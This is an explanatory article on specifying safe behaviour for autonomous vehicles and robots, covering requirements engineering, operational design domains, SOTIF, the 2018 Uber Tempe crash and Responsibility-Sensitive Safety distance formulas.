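# Specifying safe behaviour for autonomous vehicles and robots in uncertain environments

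## What a specification has to say, and why open environments make it hard

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings and move through them without a person controlling each movement. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse carts and humanoid robots. Somebody has to write down what such a machine must do before engineers can build it, a regulator can approve it, or a court can decide whether its maker was careless. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with such statements.

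Safe behaviour is fairly easy to specify for some machines, such as a factory welding arm that meets the same part in the same place all day, behind a fence that keeps people out. A road or a warehouse aisle is an open environment, which means nobody can list in advance all the weather, people, objects and events that a machine will meet there. Whoever writes the rules will miss some situations, and the machine will still have to act when it meets one of them.

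### Requirement, assumption and specification

In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a vocabulary for tracking the assumptions behind a set of rules. They distinguish the machine, which engineers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine has to deal with. Zave writes that requirements are only about the environment.

A *requirement* states what must be true in the environment, such as "the vehicle does not strike people", without referring to sensors or code. A *domain assumption* is something the designers take to be true of the environment whatever the machine does, such as a minimum level of road grip. A *specification* states how the machine's outputs must depend on its inputs so that the requirement is met when the domain assumptions hold.

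In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses a lift to show how the pieces fit together. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read a sensor in the shaft. Two facts about the lift connect what the controller does to where the car stops. The sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. If the controller switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If either fact is wrong, the same controller can leave the passengers between floors.

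Jackson writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails": anyone who grants E and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. Jackson is strict about that condition. If the deduction only goes through with the help of some further fact, then that fact is an assumption nobody wrote down, and it belongs in E.

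This explains why investigators find no bug after some accidents. The deduction is sound and the software satisfies S, but E is false.

### A robot on a wet floor

Take a warehouse robot that travels at 2 m/s, a very brisk walk, and needs 0.2 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes bite. The second is the distance over which friction uses up its energy of motion. With a friction of 0.5, typical of a dry floor, the terms come to 0.40 m and 0.41 m, so the robot stops in about 0.81 m. With a friction of 0.1, on a wet floor, the braking term grows to 2.04 m and the total to 2.44 m.

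Now put this into the scheme:

- Requirement: the robot does not strike a person standing in its path.
- Domain assumption: friction is at least 0.5.
- Specification: when the range sensor registers an object 1 m ahead, the robot applies full brakes within 0.2 seconds.

On a dry floor, the argument holds with a margin of 19 cm. If someone spills a bucket of water on the floor, the brakes still come on as early as the specification requires, but the robot reaches the person at about 1.7 m/s. Because the software has met its specification, any test that compares the two will pass.

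The arithmetic also suggests four solutions. The designers could trigger the brakes at 2.5 m, though the robot would then hardly ever move in a busy aisle. They could cap the speed at 1.2 m/s, which reduces the stopping distance on the wet floor to 1 m. They could add a means of measuring grip, which would give the specification a new input. Or they could leave the robot unchanged and have the warehouse manager keep the floor dry. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls this last kind of assumption an expectation, meaning that it prescribes behaviour the machine cannot enforce, so somebody may have to write a procedure for people to follow. All four are respectable engineering options, but they differ in who has to act and who is to blame if that person doesn't.

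Even this toy example depends on unstated assumptions. The floor is level, the load is not too heavy for the brakes, the sensor's reading is right, and the person stands still. If a worker steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead, there is not enough room to stop, even on a dry floor. Jackson thinks that the list of assumptions has no natural end. A computer is a physical object too, but its makers have worked hard to make it behave as its manual describes. Nobody has done that for a warehouse, let alone a city, so any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

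A Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in a somewhat similar way in September 1993. It landed in heavy rain, with a strong tailwind and water on the runway. The aircraft's computers allowed the spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and thrust reversers to operate only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, and the wheel brakes only when the wheels were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. According to the Polish accident commission's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* (1994), the right leg touched down 770 m along the runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers worked only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots and a passenger died.

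Van Lamsweerde attributes the accident to a false belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. That fits the late wheel brakes, but the longer delay came from a different belief, that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main landing gear legs. The commission's findings also went beyond the braking logic. The crew had added 20 knots against windshear and had not taken account of a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, and the landing distance required in those conditions was longer than the runway. Better assumptions would have helped, but they might not have prevented the accident.

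Van Lamsweerde recommends a procedure called obstacle analysis for finding false assumptions before they cause an accident. Engineers suppose that an assumption is false, ask what could make it so, and keep asking until they reach causes whose likelihood an expert can judge. The running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave. An air conditioner also speeds up the engine when it starts, so on a hot day the handbrake may release when the driver does not intend to move. For the warehouse robot, the same exercise would soon turn up water, oil, dust and worn wheels. The exercise is useful and takes little effort, but it finds only causes that someone doing the analysis already knows about.

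### Drawing a line round the conditions

Makers of automated vehicles can also promise automated driving only under limited conditions. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits, without a human driver. Those limits are its *operational design domain* (ODD), the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which its makers designed it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, is a motorway system that hands control back to the person at the wheel when it reaches its limits. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) lists its conditions as heavy traffic on an Autobahn with at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnels and a speed of up to 60 km/h. Heavy rain, thick fog or a construction site prompts the handover.

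In Jackson's terms, an ODD is a set of domain assumptions that the maker has written down. The vehicle can check at least part of the ODD while driving, which is an advantage over the assumption about the warehouse floor, though such monitoring has its own problems.

The words in an ODD have to mean the same to the maker, the regulator and the insurer. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which engineers know by its number, ISO 34503, supplies a common vocabulary in the form of a tree. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, puts three headings at the top:

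- Scenery elements are the things that stay in place: zones such as schools and ports, the drivable area with its lanes, signs, edges and surface, junctions, and permanent or temporary structures. A bridge that opens for ships belongs here, because its state changes and its location does not.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, lighting, and the vehicle's data connections.
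- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

A maker who names a branch of the tree accepts everything under it, so "rainfall" includes cloudbursts. If the system copes only with light rain, the maker has to go down a level and write "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Conditions can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, and they can have a time limit, such as two minutes of heavy rain. ISO calls for an objective measure for every attribute because engineers are less likely to disagree about a rain gauge reading than about whether it is raining hard.

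None of this makes the list complete. ISO keeps the ODD apart from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions of the place where the vehicle will work, and concedes that in all practical cases the ODD will not cover everything that occurs there. (The text wavers a little: elsewhere it expects the ODD of any system working in a place to include all of that place's conditions.)

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard's tree is misnamed, because it classifies features of the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes with every new sensor. Shakeri treats the world as the set of all combinations of attribute values and an ODD as a subset of it. A few conditions can define that subset, for example that the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians and the speed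 is below 60 km/h. People write conditions instead of listing situations because even twenty attributes with three values each make about 3.5 billion combinations. This approach is tidier than the tree, but the set contains only those dimensions of the world that somebody thought to name.

### What silence means

If an ODD does not mention fog, whether the vehicle may drive in fog depends on a convention. A *permissive* definition includes anything unlisted, while a *restrictive* definition excludes it. ASAM, an association that writes standards for the car industry's testing tools, illustrates the difference with a blank page in its concept paper for OpenODD, a computer-readable language for ODDs. If the ODD is blank, the vehicle may go anywhere and do anything in the vocabulary under the permissive convention, but may not drive at all under the restrictive one.

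The choice of mode determines what happens when an author forgets a condition. If the author forgets fog, a restrictive ODD keeps the vehicle off the road on foggy days, and customers will soon complain, whereas a permissive one lets it drive into the fog. ASAM's example is a permissive ODD that doesn't mention lane width and so includes lanes of 1.5 m, too narrow for an ordinary car. The restrictive mode looks like the safer default, but it takes more work because the author must also think of every harmless condition. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), who adapt the idea to farm machines in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, note that OpenODD allows authors to set the mode separately for each attribute.

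Neither mode helps with a condition that the vocabulary does not cover. If no attribute describes a fallen power line, the vehicle has nothing to compare with its limits, so a definition that excludes the power line on paper will not keep the vehicle away from it. ASAM accepts this and argues that, because the world is open, an ODD can be complete only relative to a reference, meaning that it places every attribute in some chosen vocabulary either inside or outside the ODD.

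A second gap, which listing more conditions cannot close, is that an ODD does not specify how a vehicle must behave. "Motorway, light rain, up to 105 km/h" describes where a lorry may drive, but not how much room it must leave when it changes lanes there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), from the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, makes this criticism and proposes a catalogue of 21 behaviours for motorways, cities and freight yards. Each behaviour becomes testable once it has a context and a measure of success, for instance a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. In Jackson's scheme the ODD belongs in E and the behaviours in S, so a maker who has written only an ODD has written half of the argument. The catalogue is itself a list, and the paper does not present it as complete.

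### When nothing has broken

Car makers have long had methods for dealing with parts that fail. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as programming errors, and by random hardware faults, such as a failed chip. Methods of this kind apply if the warehouse robot runs someone over because a brake relay has stuck.

The wet floor case is different because every part worked. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, a hazard that arises when nothing has broken but the design or its specification does not cover the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with these hazards. The specification may be insufficient, as when nobody wrote a rule for slippery floors, or the performance may be insufficient, as when a working range sensor detects dark clothing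 too late. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and help from remote staff when it can lead to a hazard, but not cyberattacks. ISO has had the standard listed for revision since October 2025.

An insufficiency in a design can remain harmless for years until a *triggering condition*, such as low sun or standing water, turns it into hazardous behaviour. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the main work of SOTIF is searching for triggering conditions, and engineers start from the specification and the ODD. This search closely resembles van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis and shares the weakness that people search where they know to look.

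SOTIF makes that weakness explicit by dividing the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether the vehicle is safe in them. The wet floor is unknown and unsafe until a tester pours water on the floor and sees the robot slide, which makes it known and unsafe. It becomes known and safe once the engineers add the speed limit of 1.2 m/s and the robot passes a second test. The remaining area, unknown and safe, contains scenarios that nobody has thought of but that the robot would handle well. The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the maker should prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

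Engineers can work through the known unsafe scenarios one at a time, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones are left, which is a statistical problem. The number of unknown scenarios can also grow after testing, because a new machine changes the environment it works in. Jackson points out that the assumptions have to hold in the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that the machine's effects on traffic and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always brake for them may start to step out in front of them.

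A vehicle therefore needs a *fallback* as well as its *nominal behaviour*, which is what it does when its sensors work and its domain assumptions hold. The fallback is what the system does when it fails or leaves its ODD, and it should bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. ISO allows a vehicle that is about to leave its ODD to head for that state, ask a person to take over, or carry on in a reduced mode.

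When a machine hurts someone, or nearly does, an investigator can use the scheme to ask four questions. Suppose the warehouse robot has hit a worker.

- Was the requirement at fault? Perhaps it protected people standing in the aisle and forgot anyone kneeling at a shelf.
- Was the assumption at fault? The floor was wet.
- Was the specification at fault? Perhaps the designers allowed for a wet floor and set the braking distance too short for it anyway.
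- Was the evidence at fault? Perhaps somebody measured the friction once, on a clean floor in summer, and the tests never left that floor.

A failure can have more than one of these causes, as at Warsaw, and different people have to fix each one. A customer or regulator has to correct a faulty requirement, someone who knows the warehouse has to correct a wrong assumption, and an engineer has to correct a faulty specification. If the evidence is bad, someone has to measure again, and until then the answers about the other three are partly guesswork.

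## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to monitor the system and take control in an emergency. Herzberg's death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

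The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators found no defect in the brakes, lights or tyres, and the ADS had reported no sensor failure during the trip. The car was also inside its ODD. Uber had limited testing in Tempe to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and had excluded heavy rain and snow but not darkness. The road was dry and lit by street lights that night, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Since nothing had broken, the crash resulted from a functional insufficiency, and the problem must lie in what the designers assumed or specified.

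### From detection to impact

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. From their data the ADS classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown, and then predicted where it would go. For Herzberg, the NTSB recovered this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
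| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all below) | Stationary; not on the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not on the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not on the car's path |
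| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly on the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully on its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully on its path |

The car slowed a little towards the end because its route turned right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The ADS planned to steer past her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the ADS registered an emergency for the first time. It then held back its braking for one second, as its designers had specified. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

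The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At the first detection the car was about 107 m from her. The Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 22 m to stop from 44 mph. In principle it could have driven on for four seconds after the first detection, braked fully, and still stopped short of her.

### How the software predicted her path

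The ADS predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from the positions it had already occupied. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object lay directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate the pedestrian's movement from the measured speed, but only while it kept that classification, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

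IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's account supports this reading, but the agency's analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians and did not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. The difference matters for fixing the software, because failing to recognise people is a perception weakness, whereas leaving out the goal amounts to a domain assumption that people cross at crosswalks.

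The assumption was false in Tempe, and people at Uber knew it. The company trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. Obstacle analysis would have needed little imagination here, because someone only had to tell the software team what the drivers were taught in training.

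The law gives the designers little cover. Arizona requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, and the NTSB counts Herzberg's crossing there, while impaired by drugs, among the contributing factors. But Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, and that includes people who cross in the wrong place. (Some methods, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, make designers state openly what they assume about other road users.)

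The ADS also discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar's unknown object had no history, so the ADS predicted that it would stay still. At 4.2 seconds, the ADS reclassified it as a vehicle, treated it as a new object, and again predicted that it would stay still. Three tenths of a second later, the ADS had a little history for the vehicle and assumed a vehicle's goal, so it predicted that the object would drive up the left lane. The ADS discarded that history when the classification changed again. Herzberg walked roughly 9 m across the road in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and a line through her successive positions would have pointed across the car's lane.

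Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying the object as a bicycle, so its history built up, yet the predicted path still ran along the left lane. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed history against goal, but it seems to have relied mostly on the goal it assigned to the bicycle.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, treats the crash as a trade-off between accuracy and speed, in which the sensors gave conflicting readings of the pedestrian until it was too late. The recorded data fit this only loosely. The NTSB attributes every classification after the first radar detection to the lidar, so the conflict was mostly between successive classifications, and the system never settled on a pedestrian. The paper still makes a good recommendation, that a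 vehicle should be able to estimate how inaccurate its own perception is. If an object's classification changes from vehicle to unknown to bicycle within three seconds, the vehicle has reason to slow down, whatever the object turns out to be.

### Braking late to avoid braking for nothing

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or by changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second. Uber told the investigators it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

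That worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months, though the NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms.

With sensors of a given quality, designers can only exchange one kind of error for the other. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking does less harm on average when

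pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of a hazard reaches about 0.1 per cent. It would then brake for nothing very often, which few passengers would tolerate. Another second of data should move the probability closer to 0 or 1, but at 44 mph the car travels 20 m in that second, nearly its whole stopping distance.

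If an attentive safety driver is going to brake anyway, a missed detection does little harm, so M shrinks and it makes sense to wait. Uber's delay therefore depended on assuming that Vasquez would be attentive, as well as on a judgement about the sensors. The ADS gave her no signal when the one-second delay began. It alerted her only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

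The rule for what the ADS did after the one-second suppression is harder to defend. The ADS braked hard only if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

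The delay probably made less difference than the limits on braking. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Correctly predicting Herzberg's path would have given the car seconds more to brake.

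### Volvo's brakes and the safety driver

The XC90 comes with a factory-installed system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

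Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and Uber's car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which the pedestrian function could work. But Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it. An unmodified car from a dealer might well have been safer for Herzberg than Uber's.

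Vasquez, the safety driver, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and a television show was streaming on her phone account throughout. According to NHPR, her lawyers later argued that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause.

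Its list of contributing factors begins with Uber. People are very poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one, whereas its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras in the cars filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the safety driver's attentiveness was an expectation, meaning an assumption that the software cannot enforce, and Uber did little to ensure it.

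The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use Tempe as a worked example of how responsibility spreads across many people and organisations. They warn that the human operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for the results of other people's design decisions. The label fits Vasquez only in part. She neglected her main task, but Uber's system gave her no useful warning, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for her inattention.

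### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and at no more than 25 mph. By then the ADS could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's past positions when the classification changed. It no longer suppressed braking for one second, and it braked hard even when it could only soften a crash. Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, so the factory system could stay on. Each car again carried two employees, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

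Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on the crash its engineers had most reason to study. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the September software also contained other changes, so the result does not show which change was responsible for the improvement. Because the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian so early, the simulation was also a poor test of how it would handle a classification that kept changing.

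Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay. But a car can stop from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can collect more data before it has to brake hard. The Pittsburgh tests therefore could not show how often a car with the same settings would have braked unnecessarily at the speed Uber had used in Tempe.

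## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for keeping a safe distance

Uber's designers built an assumption about where people cross the road into their software, where nobody outside the company could examine or challenge it. In 2017, the year before the Tempe crash, three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed that designers state such assumptions openly, as numbers, and prove what follows from them. They called this approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

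Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires that a car never cause a crash. It does not require that a car never be in one, because no car can meet that requirement. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying parked. The meaning of "cause" comes from the duty of care in tort law, the law under which people sue for harm. A driver owes other people reasonable care, which means allowing for their ordinary mistakes but not for everything they could conceivably do.

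The researchers also wanted an alternative to proving safety by miles driven. They estimate that human driving results in about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show this on the road, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after each change to the planning software.

RSS rests on five rules that most driving instructors would recognise:

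- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way. A green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Most of the paper turns these rules into inequalities between distances, speeds and accelerations. The rule about the car in front gives the simplest one.

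### The following distance

One car follows another along a single lane, and the driver in front suddenly brakes as hard as possible. The follower needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which it can still stop without touching the car in front. It depends on six quantities:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car.
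- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car applies once it has responded.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car applies.

During the response time the rear car covers v_rρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in v²/(2b), so the rear car needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

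d = max(0, v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The zero is there because the difference can be negative when the front car is much faster, and a gap cannot be.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.3 m while responding and 120.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 56.3 m. The safe distance is therefore about 79 m, which the rear car covers in 2.6 seconds. Changing only the braking figures gives quite different answers:

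| Rear car's braking, b_min (m/s²) | Front car's braking, b_max (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 119 |
| 4 | no limit (stops dead) | 135 |

About 60 of the 79 metres are needed because the front car might brake twice as hard as the follower, so the response time matters less than the difference in braking.

Engineers do not agree on what b_min means. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) defines it as the least braking the car can achieve in an emergency. If braking is comfortable up to 4 m/s² and the car can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, the first definition gives a gap of 79 m and the second a gap of 19 m for the same car on the same road.

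### Why the guarantee holds

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The car must then make the *proper response*. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof is by induction over time. If the gap is safe now, it must fall below d before the cars can touch, and the rear car begins the proper response at that moment. By definition, d is the gap from which this response avoids a collision, so the rear car reaches either a safe gap or a standstill without hitting anything. The same argument applies from that point on.

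In Jackson's terms, the requirement is that the rear car does not hit the one in front, and the specification is the proper response. The domain assumptions are that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards, that the rear car's brakes deliver b_min, and that the rear car's measurements are right. If these assumptions hold and the rear car follows the specification, the requirement is met.

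The car can check the rule without predicting anything, since d depends only on present speeds and a few constants. In traffic, it applies the rule to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add similar rules for sideways distance, junctions and priority, and prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed them, a result they call utopia.

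A manufacturer can get some of the benefit without proving anything about its neural networks. Hasuo describes a design in which the main software drives without restriction while a simple monitor measures the gap. When the gap is about to fall below d, the monitor hands control to a simple braking program that carries out the proper response. This protects the car only in situations for which someone has written and proved a rule. Each type of situation needs its own rule, and there are a great many types.

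*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, goes further than a pencil-and-paper proof. It expresses the rule for following distance in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling moving objects, and proves that no collision occurs.

The original proof is correct, but it assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, so that the front car always has the better brakes. Engineers can misuse the formula by applying it when this is not so. Koopman and colleagues noticed that it can then fail, because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up at 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 20 m/s that can brake at only 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 8.6 m. But the car stays faster than the lorry for three seconds and gains 21 m in that time, so it would hit the lorry,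 even though its calculated stopping position is behind the lorry's. For such cases, Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation of the gap at the moment when the two speeds match.

### A wet road the car does not know about

Suppose that rain cuts the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² and the car does not detect the change. It still obeys the rule using the old value, and so keeps a gap of 79 m. When the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 175 m to stop but has only 135 m. It hits the stationary car at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

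The designers could set b_min to 3 permanently, which adds 40 m to the required gap on every dry day. Or they could argue that rain affects both cars, lower b_max to 6 and keep the gap at 100 m. Koopman and colleagues explain that the second option is risky because the two cars' tyres may not run over the same patches of road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

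If the car is unsure how slippery the road is, the guarantee holds only if the car assumes the weakest braking it cannot rule out. A car that is 95 per cent certain the road is dry still has to keep a distance of 119 m, because the formula does not include probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters may differ on wet roads, ice and snow, but do not explain how a car would know in time which set to use.

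The required following distance varies widely when roads can be icy. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps from 1.4 m, when the follower brakes at 1 g or better and the front car at no more than 0.3 g, to 727 m, when the follower is on ice and the front car has exceptional grip. People would not accept a car that left a 727 m gap in summer. No choice of braking values covers every event. The paper's examples of exceptions include a spilled cargo of slime eels and a front car that hits a boulder which has just fallen onto the road.

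Their remedy is to divide the ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "hill with possible ice". Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. It might move to the ice setting before a bridge in near-freezing weather, whether or not it has detected any ice. The proofs still hold, and the uncertainty is now whether the car has picked the right region. This is an improvement because engineers can test how often a car picks wrongly, though Koopman and colleagues concede that it might look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere. They left the mathematics of switching to future work.

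*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera to choose the setting. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in pictures and answers in words, labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, which limits the braking in the RSS formula. Poor visibility adds a further margin that grows with speed.

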